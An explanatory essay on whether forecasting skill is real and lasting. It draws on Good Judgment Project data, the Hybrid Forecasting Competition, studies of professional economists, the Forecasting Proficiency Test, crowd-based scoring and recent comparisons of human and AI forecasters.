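*Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* describes a chart that fits this explanation. The chart compares superforecasters with a group called "top-team individuals". The gap between the two groups was wide in the second and third years but not in the first, before the elite teams existed.

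The most direct test would randomly assign half of the top 2% to elite teams and leave the other half where they were. The project moved its top performers as a group, so this comparison isn't possible. The next best method is to compare people who just made the cut-off with people who just missed it. Their first-year scores are nearly the same, so a large gap the next year probably comes from the teams. Researchers who made this kind of comparison with the project's data found that teamwork itself improved accuracy.

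Mellers and colleagues attribute only part of the superforecasters' success to selection, calling them "partly discovered and partly created". They explain the success by cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and a better working environment.

The evidence for the "discovered" part comes mainly from forecasters outside the elite teams. About 98% of forecasters did not join an elite team in a given year, so the teams can't explain much of the correlation of 0.65. A gain of 0.9 standard deviations for the other 2% would raise it by only about 0.02.

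Ordinary teams and training could also create lasting differences. The project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probability, which improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Someone who kept this advantage for several years would look more skilled than an equally able person who was never trained. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that researchers generally compare forecasters with others in equivalent experimental conditions, which should remove most of this effect.

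### Effort and updating

Some of the lasting differences may come from effort. In *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, someone who had been a superforecaster from the beginning writes that the biggest difference between top forecasters and the rest was how often they updated their forecasts. Many poor performers stopped taking part, but their old forecasts continued to count. The best performers sometimes changed a forecast after the event had happened, a couple of days before the question closed, which noticeably improved their scores.

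Suppose two people both give a 30% chance that a government will fall within 100 days, and it survives. One never returns to the site and scores 0.09 every day. The other lowers the forecast steadily to zero by the deadline and averages about 0.03. The second person's score is three times better, even though their first forecasts were identical.

The superforecaster in the discussion compares the tournament to an online game in which players need ability but must also outspend their rivals, though here they spend time. One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps 15 minutes a day making predictions but several hours reading news and listening to podcasts.

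Whether reliably noticing when the facts have changed counts as forecasting skill depends on what the forecasts are for. An intelligence agency benefits from people who do this, but they might have no advantage in a football pool where everyone submits one set of picks before kick-off. A drop in effort can also hide ability. Kokotajlo suspects that the correlation of 0.65 understates how predictable accuracy is, because volunteers who have children, fall ill or change jobs may stop following the news.

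The project's volunteers also chose which questions to answer. In the first two years, they attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions, and the number attempted had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Researchers standardised scores within each question, which removes most of the advantage of choosing easy ones. Question choice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the persistence, though it could have helped some individuals.

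### Are 100 questions enough?

Aldous argues that a tournament of 100 questions may be too short to find the best forecasters. Promoting each year's top performers assumes that a high rank is strong evidence of ability, and Aldous thinks this assumption "deserves some scrutiny".

The correlation of 0.65 across the whole field could arise even if the order at the top were nearly random. In Aldous's model with 300 contestants, the most accurate ones never win. Yet if the same contestants entered a second tournament, their scores in the two would have a correlation of more than 0.7, because 100 questions are easily enough to distinguish people whose forecasts are typically 25 percentage points off from those who are 5 points off.

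However, the project needed a group of very good forecasters, and missing some of the best didn't matter much. If scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.65, people who score in the top 2% have an average true skill almost two standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly the level of the top 3%. More than half of the people whose true skill is in the top 2% would not be selected. Even in Aldous's less favourable model, the typical winner is more accurate than about two thirds of the field.

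Aldous also points out that if selection did little to find ability, the superforecasters' results would strengthen the case for training.

A single forecast can't show whether forecasters have lasting skill. A commenter in the online discussion argues that superforecasting does not exist because superforecasters gave only a 23% chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union in 2016. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.59, which is very poor. But even when a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, events given a 23% chance happen almost one time in four.

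### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, allows a test of lasting skill without the project's elite teams. It randomly assigned forecasters to research groups, so people didn't choose a group for its reputation. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied one group's forecasters over two seasons.

Many volunteers made few or no forecasts in the first season. Of the 1,939 who completed the initial tests, 559 made at least one forecast and 326 made at least five. Those 326 answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions. The standard deviation was 26, so a few people must have answered far more than the rest. In the second season, the researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly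 session to be paid, so their participation varied less.

For each season, Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions into the half that settled first and the half that settled later, then correlated people's accuracy on the two halves. They measured accuracy in three ways. The simplest averaged each person's standardised scores across questions. The second also adjusted for how far ahead of the outcome each person forecast, and the third used item response theory.

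| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average number answered | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves, simple measure | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Correlation, allowing for timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation, item response theory | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Both halves fell within one season, so end-of-season promotion can't explain these correlations. Each correlation is for only half a season. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability for a full season would be about 0.53 to 0.57 in the first year and 0.70 to 0.80 in the second. The Good Judgment Project's 0.65 lies between these ranges.

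The paid workers each answered almost four times as many questions as the volunteers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this alone could raise the correlation from 0.36 to nearly 0.7, so skill did not necessarily vary more among the paid workers than among the volunteers.

In the second season, skill remained stable among people with similar levels of activity, and adjusting for the timing of forecasts made it look more stable. If early or late forecasting were the main reason for the differences, that adjustment should have lowered the correlation. But differences in effort could account for some of the remaining stability, because a careless worker who typed in the first numbers that came to mind each week would score badly in both halves of the season.

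### When past accuracy overtakes tests

Tournament organisers have no record of a new entrant's accuracy, so they may use psychological tests instead. In the first season, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Himmelstein and colleagues then compared how well the test results and what people had already done in the tournament predicted accuracy on later questions.

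The tests were helpful at first, but in both seasons past performance became the better predictor once as few as 20 questions had been settled. Past performance here includes people's activity as well as their accuracy. In the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than their accuracy until about 40 questions had been settled. The researchers had already allowed for the number of different questions each person answered, so this partly reflects how often people returned to update their forecasts. In the second season, when activity varied less, accuracy was the best of these predictors from the start.

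The figure of 20 questions refers to questions settled in the tournament, and many people had answered only some of them. People's results on these questions predict their later accuracy better than the tests do, but that doesn't mean 20 questions are enough to identify an excellent forecaster.

The researchers also predicted accuracy on a final set of held-out questions. In the first season, test scores alone correlated with this later accuracy at 0.22, while measures of accuracy and activity on the first 60 questions correlated with it at 0.28 to 0.41. In the second season, when past performance covered 150 questions, the correlations were 0.21 for test scores and 0.48 to 0.55 for past performance. Adding test scores to past performance made little difference in either season.

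Identifying good forecasters more accurately doesn't always improve group forecasts much. In the first season, weighting people by the best measure of past accuracy improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.136 to 0.119, but weighting them by the tests alone did almost as well. In the second season, giving more weight to people with better records improved the score from about 0.170 to 0.162. Averaging forecasts already cancels many individual errors, so there is less for the weights to correct.

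### Comparing the signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill from over 20 papers and grouped them into five types. They list them roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

1. past accuracy
2. agreement with other forecasters
3. behaviour in the tournament, such as frequent updating
4. results of psychological tests
5. expertise, such as qualifications or knowledge of the subject

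Agreement with others ranks above qualifications because a crowd's average forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members, so organisers can use it as a provisional answer. This lets them compare people before they know any outcomes. If the crowd says 70%, a forecast of 65% is only 0.0025 away in squared error, while one of 30% is 0.16 away. But someone who knows better than the crowd will look unskilled until the results come in.

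Accuracy can also miss part of a person's value to a group. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make the same forecast. The twentieth may be using information that the others lack. Some researchers therefore measure how much worse the group's forecast becomes when they leave a person out.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared several signs of skill in the Good Judgment Project's data. They had an AI model, GPT-4o, check forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying and showing extreme confidence. They used one season's results to weight the patterns, then gave each person a single score for their explanations in the next season and compared it with their accuracy that season.

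The table gives each measure's average correlation with forecasters' accuracy in the later season, across three pairs of consecutive seasons. The first row uses forecasters' records from the earlier season, and the other rows use what they did and wrote in the later season.

| Sign of skill | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Making small updates | 0.57 |
| AI score for written explanations | 0.55 |
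| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Older methods of text analysis | 0.43 |
| Length of explanations | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor in every pair of seasons, with correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71. But these correlations also reflect how many questions people answered, because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's standardised score by the share of questions they had answered. Suppose two people both beat the average by 0.5 standard deviations per question, but one answers 90% of the questions and the other 30%. Their adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.15. If they do the same the next season, their adjusted scores will differ again, even though they are equally accurate.

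The comparison also covers only people who had answered at least five questions in the earlier season and written explanations for at least five in the later one. The researchers got similar results when they dropped these requirements or raised them to ten questions.

Past accuracy is much less useful for judging a single forecast, because luck affects a single score much more than a season's average. Its correlation with how far one forecast beat the crowd was 0.13, slightly below the 0.16 for the AI's assessment of the explanation.

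The AI scores were better at finding weak forecasters than at distinguishing the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine groups by these scores, accuracy rose by 0.24 standard units from the lowest group to the third, but by only 0.08 from the seventh to the ninth.

### Are professional economists equally good?

Tournaments among professionals are often much smaller. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two COVID-19 tournaments for public health practitioners in England. Nine people took part in both, and their two results were minimally correlated. But even if the true correlation were 0.36, as in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's first season, a sample of nine people would show a correlation below 0.1 about a quarter of the time.

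Economists have much longer records. In *Who Forecasts Better?* (1987), Stekler ranked the contributors to Blue Chip, a regular survey of US economic forecasts, and concluded that some were significantly better than others. Batchelor replied in *All Forecasters Are Equal* (1990) that Stekler had applied the statistical test incorrectly. When Batchelor corrected it, the rankings gave no significant evidence that the forecasters differed in ability.

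Such a test adds up each person's ranks over several years. If 20 equally skilled economists are ranked for six years, each person's ranks should total about 63, with a standard deviation of about 14. A much wider spread of totals would suggest that the same people keep finishing near the top or bottom.

Batchelor's title is a stronger claim than a test like this can support. Suppose one of the 20 economists is more accurate than each of the others 60% of the time. That economist's ranks over six years would be expected to add up to about 52, which is less than one standard deviation better than average. A test of six years of rankings would usually miss a difference that small.

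*Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2012) uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have forecast figures such as growth and inflation every quarter since 1968. Participants join, leave and skip quarters, so some forecast harder periods than others.

To correct for this, the researchers divided each economist's squared error by the panel's average for the same period. An economist whose squared error is 2 during a recession, when the average is 4, scores 0.5. If the same economist's squared error is 0.5 in a calm quarter, when the average is 0.25, the score is 2. This gives each quarter a similar influence on the final average, so a single recession doesn't decide the ranking.

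They then used a bootstrap, a method that creates many artificial data sets from the real one. As in the simulated pool without skill, the computer reassigned the forecasts at random, here among the economists who had answered in each period, so each economist kept the same gaps in their record.

The best economists did about as well as the luckiest members of a panel would if everyone on it were equally skilled. But a relatively small group performed much worse than luck could explain.

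The best economists' scores were unremarkable, and this result is more convincing because the method should make skill easy to find. Reassigning forecasts breaks up people's habits, as shuffling picks game by game does, so an economist who is always optimistic could beat the reassigned forecasts throughout a long boom without any lasting skill.

### Why the two fields might differ

One likely reason is that the economists are more alike. They have similar training, study the same official statistics and can read each other's published forecasts. The Good Judgment Project accepted thousands of volunteers, who probably varied much more in ability and commitment. When forecasters differ less in ability, luck determines more of their ranking, as in the paradox of skill.

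Economists' records also contain fewer separate tests. The project asked more than 100 questions a season about many countries and subjects. An economic survey produces one growth figure per quarter, and a single recession can make forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation wrong for several quarters in a row. If we record only which of two economists was closer each quarter, it takes about 190 quarters, or 48 years, to reliably detect someone who is closer 60% of the time. Using the size of the errors would take less time, but few economists stay on a panel long enough to make small differences clear.

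The contests also differ in how much they reward frequent updating. Members of an economic panel all answer the same survey at about the same time, while people in the Good Judgment Project who checked the news every day could keep improving their forecasts until a question closed. If the economists had been able to revise their forecasts daily, the most attentive ones might have outperformed the rest.

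Finally, some of the contrast comes from the methods. The project's correlation of 0.65 covers all forecasters, including consistently poor ones, whereas D'Agostino and colleagues looked separately at the top and bottom of the ranking. Leaving the worst player out of the Superbru data lowered its reliability from 0.51 to 0.40. A similar check on only the project's forecasters who never joined an elite team would show how much of the correlation remains among good forecasters.

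## Does forecasting skill carry over between subjects, and can a short test find it?

The Good Judgment Project's correlation of 0.65 shows that people who did well on one mixed set of questions tended to do well on the next. That could happen even if skill in one subject didn't help in any other. Suppose a quarter of each season's questions are about economics, and Lena beats the other forecasters' Brier scores by 0.08 on those questions but only matches them on the rest. Her average lead is 0.02 in both seasons, which makes her look like a good all-round forecaster even though she is only good at economics.

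Researchers have to score the same people separately on each subject to find out whether those who are accurate on one tend to be accurate on another.

### A study that would settle it for sport

Several hundred people would give probabilities for a season of soccer matches and for about 100 world events in the same months, with one deadline for each question. Researchers would then correlate people's scores on the two sets. Luck weakens this correlation, so they would correct for it:

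correlation between skills = correlation between scores / √(reliability of soccer scores × reliability of world-event scores)

Suppose the reliabilities are 0.5 for soccer, about the figure for Superbru, and 0.65 for world events. Even if both sets measured exactly the same skill, the scores would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.65), or 0.57. A correlation of 0.30 between the scores would therefore imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the skills. Differences in soccer skill would then account for about 28% of the variance in skill at forecasting world events.

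With 300 participants, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate would run from about 0.34 to 0.70. With 50, it would run from almost zero to more than 0.9, so an office pool is too small for this study.

As in a single contest, effort and copying could both look like skill, because careless people would do badly in both subjects and people who copied market odds would do well in both. Researchers could separate judgement from copying by recording the market odds at each deadline and checking whether, in both subjects, a person's forecasts are more accurate than the odds when the two differ.

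A third set of questions, on another sport, would show how far the skill extends. If skill at forecasting soccer had a correlation of 0.8 with skill at forecasting basketball but only 0.4 with skill at forecasting politics, part of soccer forecasting skill would be specific to sport.

Nobody seems to have published a study like this. The closest evidence comes from a psychological test for forecasters and from a tournament that compared superforecasters with specialists.

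### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, describes a one-hour assessment that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. It is meant to find good forecasters without a months-long tournament.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, analysed data from the same project. In a pilot study, 170 people recruited on Facebook each answered 15 forecasting questions. The main study had 1,194 people and 36 questions. Both groups also took a long series of reasoning tests, which produced 20 scores per person.

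Some of these were standard intelligence tests, such as completing a visual pattern or finding the next number in a series. Others tested reasoning about probability. One measured "denominator neglect", the mistake of preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the bigger number. Another tested how well people revise a probability given new evidence. In a typical problem, one bag has 70% red chips, another has 30%, and someone draws a chip from a bag chosen by coin toss. If the chip is red, the chance that it came from the first bag is 70%. If the chip is put back and a second draw from the same bag is also red, the chance rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

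The forecasting questions covered subjects such as economics, politics and entertainment, and all asked for the future value of a regularly published figure. One asked how much American food prices would rise in the 12 months to May 2024. People answered with quantiles. For example, a 90% quantile of 4% means the forecaster sees a 90% chance of a result below 4%. The penalty for each quantile grows with its distance from the result, and grows faster if the result falls on the side the forecaster thought unlikely.

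Combining errors in dollars with errors in percentages requires a common scale. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues subtract the result from the forecast and divide by the standard deviation of the figure's past values. If food inflation has had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, someone who forecasts 4% when the result is 3% has an error of 0.5.

### How much the test predicts

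In the pilot, people's average score on the reasoning tests correlated at 0.70 with their forecasting accuracy. In the main study, the ability estimates that Merkle and colleagues derived from the same tests correlated at about 0.67 with accuracy. These figures correspond to 49% and 45% of the variance in accuracy.

These correlations are far higher than the correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and later accuracy in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One reason may be that the competition's first-season volunteers answered only 14 questions on average, so luck affected their accuracy scores more. The Proficiency Test's forecasting questions also require numerical answers, so they probably draw on the same numerical ability as the reasoning tests. A person who misreads a scale or doesn't pay attention can miss by a huge margin on both.

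*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports in its November 2025 version that the full test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, up from a little over 60% in an earlier version. The full test should do better than reasoning tests alone because it includes real forecasts, but a correction for measurement error could also raise the figure. For example, if the reasoning tests explained 45% of the variance in measured accuracy, and that measure had a reliability of 0.6, they would explain 0.45/0.6, or 75%, of the variance in true skill.

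It is unclear what produced the rise, or whether the 75% includes a correction of this kind. Without one, the result would be remarkable, because an hour-long test would have done much better than a whole season of the Good Judgment Project, in which scores explained only about 42% of the variance in the next season's scores (0.65²).

The results are some evidence of a general skill, because people who did well on the reasoning tasks made better forecasts even though the tasks require no knowledge of food prices or elections. Himmelstein and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to base rates and better at updating probabilities forecast more accurately, even after allowing for general intelligence. But an average over mixed questions can't show how skill at politics relates to skill at economics, as Lena's case illustrates. Merkle and colleagues assume that a single number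 can describe each person's ability, which they call "surely incorrect" but useful for predicting overall accuracy.

### Weak forecasters are easier to find

Merkle and colleagues also calculated how precisely each reasoning test measures people at different levels of ability. Most of the tests were better at distinguishing between people below average than between people above it.

We would expect this if the tests are fairly easy. Suppose a question has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 2 in the two-parameter model from item response theory. Two people with skills of −1.5 and −0.5 have a 27% and a 73% chance of getting it right. Two people with skills of 1 and 2 have a 98% and a 99.8% chance, so both will almost certainly get it right, and the question is of very little use for telling which of them is better.

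A short test can be a useful first filter. The full set of reasoning tests took about 103 minutes, but six of them, which took 17 minutes together, still had a correlation of 0.61 with forecasting accuracy in the pilot. Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive version, which chooses each person's next test based on their results so far. Its predictions stopped improving after about an hour of testing.

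Himmelstein and colleagues report that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Proficiency Test. An organiser who accepted only the top quarter of applicants would therefore turn away about a third of superforecasters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are superforecasters. The organiser would accept 250 people, including about 13 of the 20. The test would have raised the share of superforecasters from 2% to about 5%, but the organiser would still need a tournament to find them among the 250.

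The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. That level of ability may be much more common than the project's 2% cut-off suggests. The questions may also leave little room for the best forecasters to stand out. It is hard to beat the recent trend by much when forecasting next month's food prices, just as it is hard for Superbru players to beat the bookmakers. Superforecasters also gained some of their advantage in the original tournament by following the news and updating their forecasts for months, which a short test doesn't reward.

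### Scoring forecasts against the crowd

People can sit the test in an hour, but organisers can't score the forecasting questions until the results are known. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, propose using the crowd's forecast as a stand-in for the result. The usual version is the squared distance between a person's forecast q and the crowd's forecast c:

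(q − c)²

Anna and Ben, from the first section, gave a home team a 70% and a 55% chance of winning when the true chance was 60%. Ben's forecast was better, but Anna would get the better Brier score six times out of ten. If the crowd says 62%, Ben scores 0.0049 and Anna 0.0064, so the method correctly puts Ben ahead before the match starts. It does so whenever the crowd's forecast is below 62.5%, the midpoint between Anna's and Ben's.

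The method works because the result of a match is always 0 or 1, which may be far from the true probability, while the crowd's forecast is usually close to it. Suppose the crowd's errors average zero and have a variance of v. Someone who forecasts q then has an expected score of

(q − p)² + v

The first term is the familiar penalty for a wrong probability, and the second cancels when we compare two people on the same question.

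Luck also affects scores much less when forecasts are scored against the crowd instead of against results. With Brier scores, the gap between two people who forecast q and r has a variance of 4p(1 − p)(q − r)², where p is the true probability. With crowd-based scores, p(1 − p) is replaced by v, the variance of the crowd's error. If the true probability is 70% and the crowd is typically 10 percentage points off, p(1 − p) is 0.21 and v is 0.01. Under these assumptions, 100 questions scored against the crowd would separate two forecasters as well as 2,100 questions scored against results.

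However, the crowd's errors don't always average zero, and a forecaster who sees something the crowd has missed will then score badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022, superforecasters put only a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Suppose Mona had said 60% and Nils 5%. Mona would get 0.33 and Nils less than 0.001 when scored against the superforecasters. Once the result was known, their Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.90.

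Setti and colleagues' model estimates a person's ability from how close they are to the typical forecast on each question, even when the outcome is already known. If most people forecast food inflation of 4% and it turns out to be 3%, someone who said 4% gets more credit than someone who said 3%. These ability estimates still predicted accuracy on other questions well, so agreement with the crowd seems to be a good sign of skill in general, even if it can mislead in particular cases.

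Crowd-based scores also give people a reason to conform. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance but expects the crowd to say 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%. Hiding the crowd's forecast makes conforming harder, but people can still guess what the crowd will say. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe other methods in which people predict both the event and their peers' answers. Someone who says 60% and correctly predicts that others will say 30% at least knows the common view.

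Past accuracy is still the better guide for people with a long record, so crowd-based scoring is most useful for new forecasters and for questions that will take years to settle.

### Generalists and subject experts

The Olympiad forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters had earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, so the tournament is a rough test of whether their skill carries over.

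They were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Superforecasters therefore seem to have kept a large advantage over the public on subjects outside their specialties. Effort may explain part of this advantage, since the tournament rewarded accuracy and gave participants months to work on their forecasts. They also didn't need much specialist knowledge to do well. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, so a habit of expecting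 little change would have worked in every subject.

The groups scored similarly overall but differed on some subjects. The first four rows of the table give the average probability each group put on what actually happened in AI, so higher is better. The last two give each group's median forecast for 2024.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | happened |
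| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 25% | 7.2% | happened |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | happened |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Experts did better on AI and superforecasters did better on climate technology. Perhaps AI experts knew something useful that superforecasters didn't. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, suggests that expertise may matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, but gives this only a 40% chance of being true. Another possible explanation is that specialists are more optimistic about their own subject, since the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in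 both fields. That optimism would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Six results from two fields are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Combining people's forecasts may help more than choosing between generalists and experts. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

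Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to participants' beliefs about long-term risks. The most and least accurate forecasters gave similar estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. Accurate short-term forecasters may still be better at long-term forecasts, but nobody will know for decades. Until then, their record doesn't support either side of the debate.

### People and AI systems on the same questions

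Common question sets also allow comparisons between people and AI systems. On ForecastBench's first 200 shared questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best AI model (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though this comparison relies on the adjustment for different questions described earlier. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market prices that ForecastBench gave them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes a more direct comparison by giving ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots the same new questions. It reports that the professionals'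 team led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions. In summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which luck could easily explain. People and bots also compete together in the Metaculus Cup, where a bot led the summer 2026 standings on 20 August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. The Cup is a looser comparison because many entrants answer only some of its questions.
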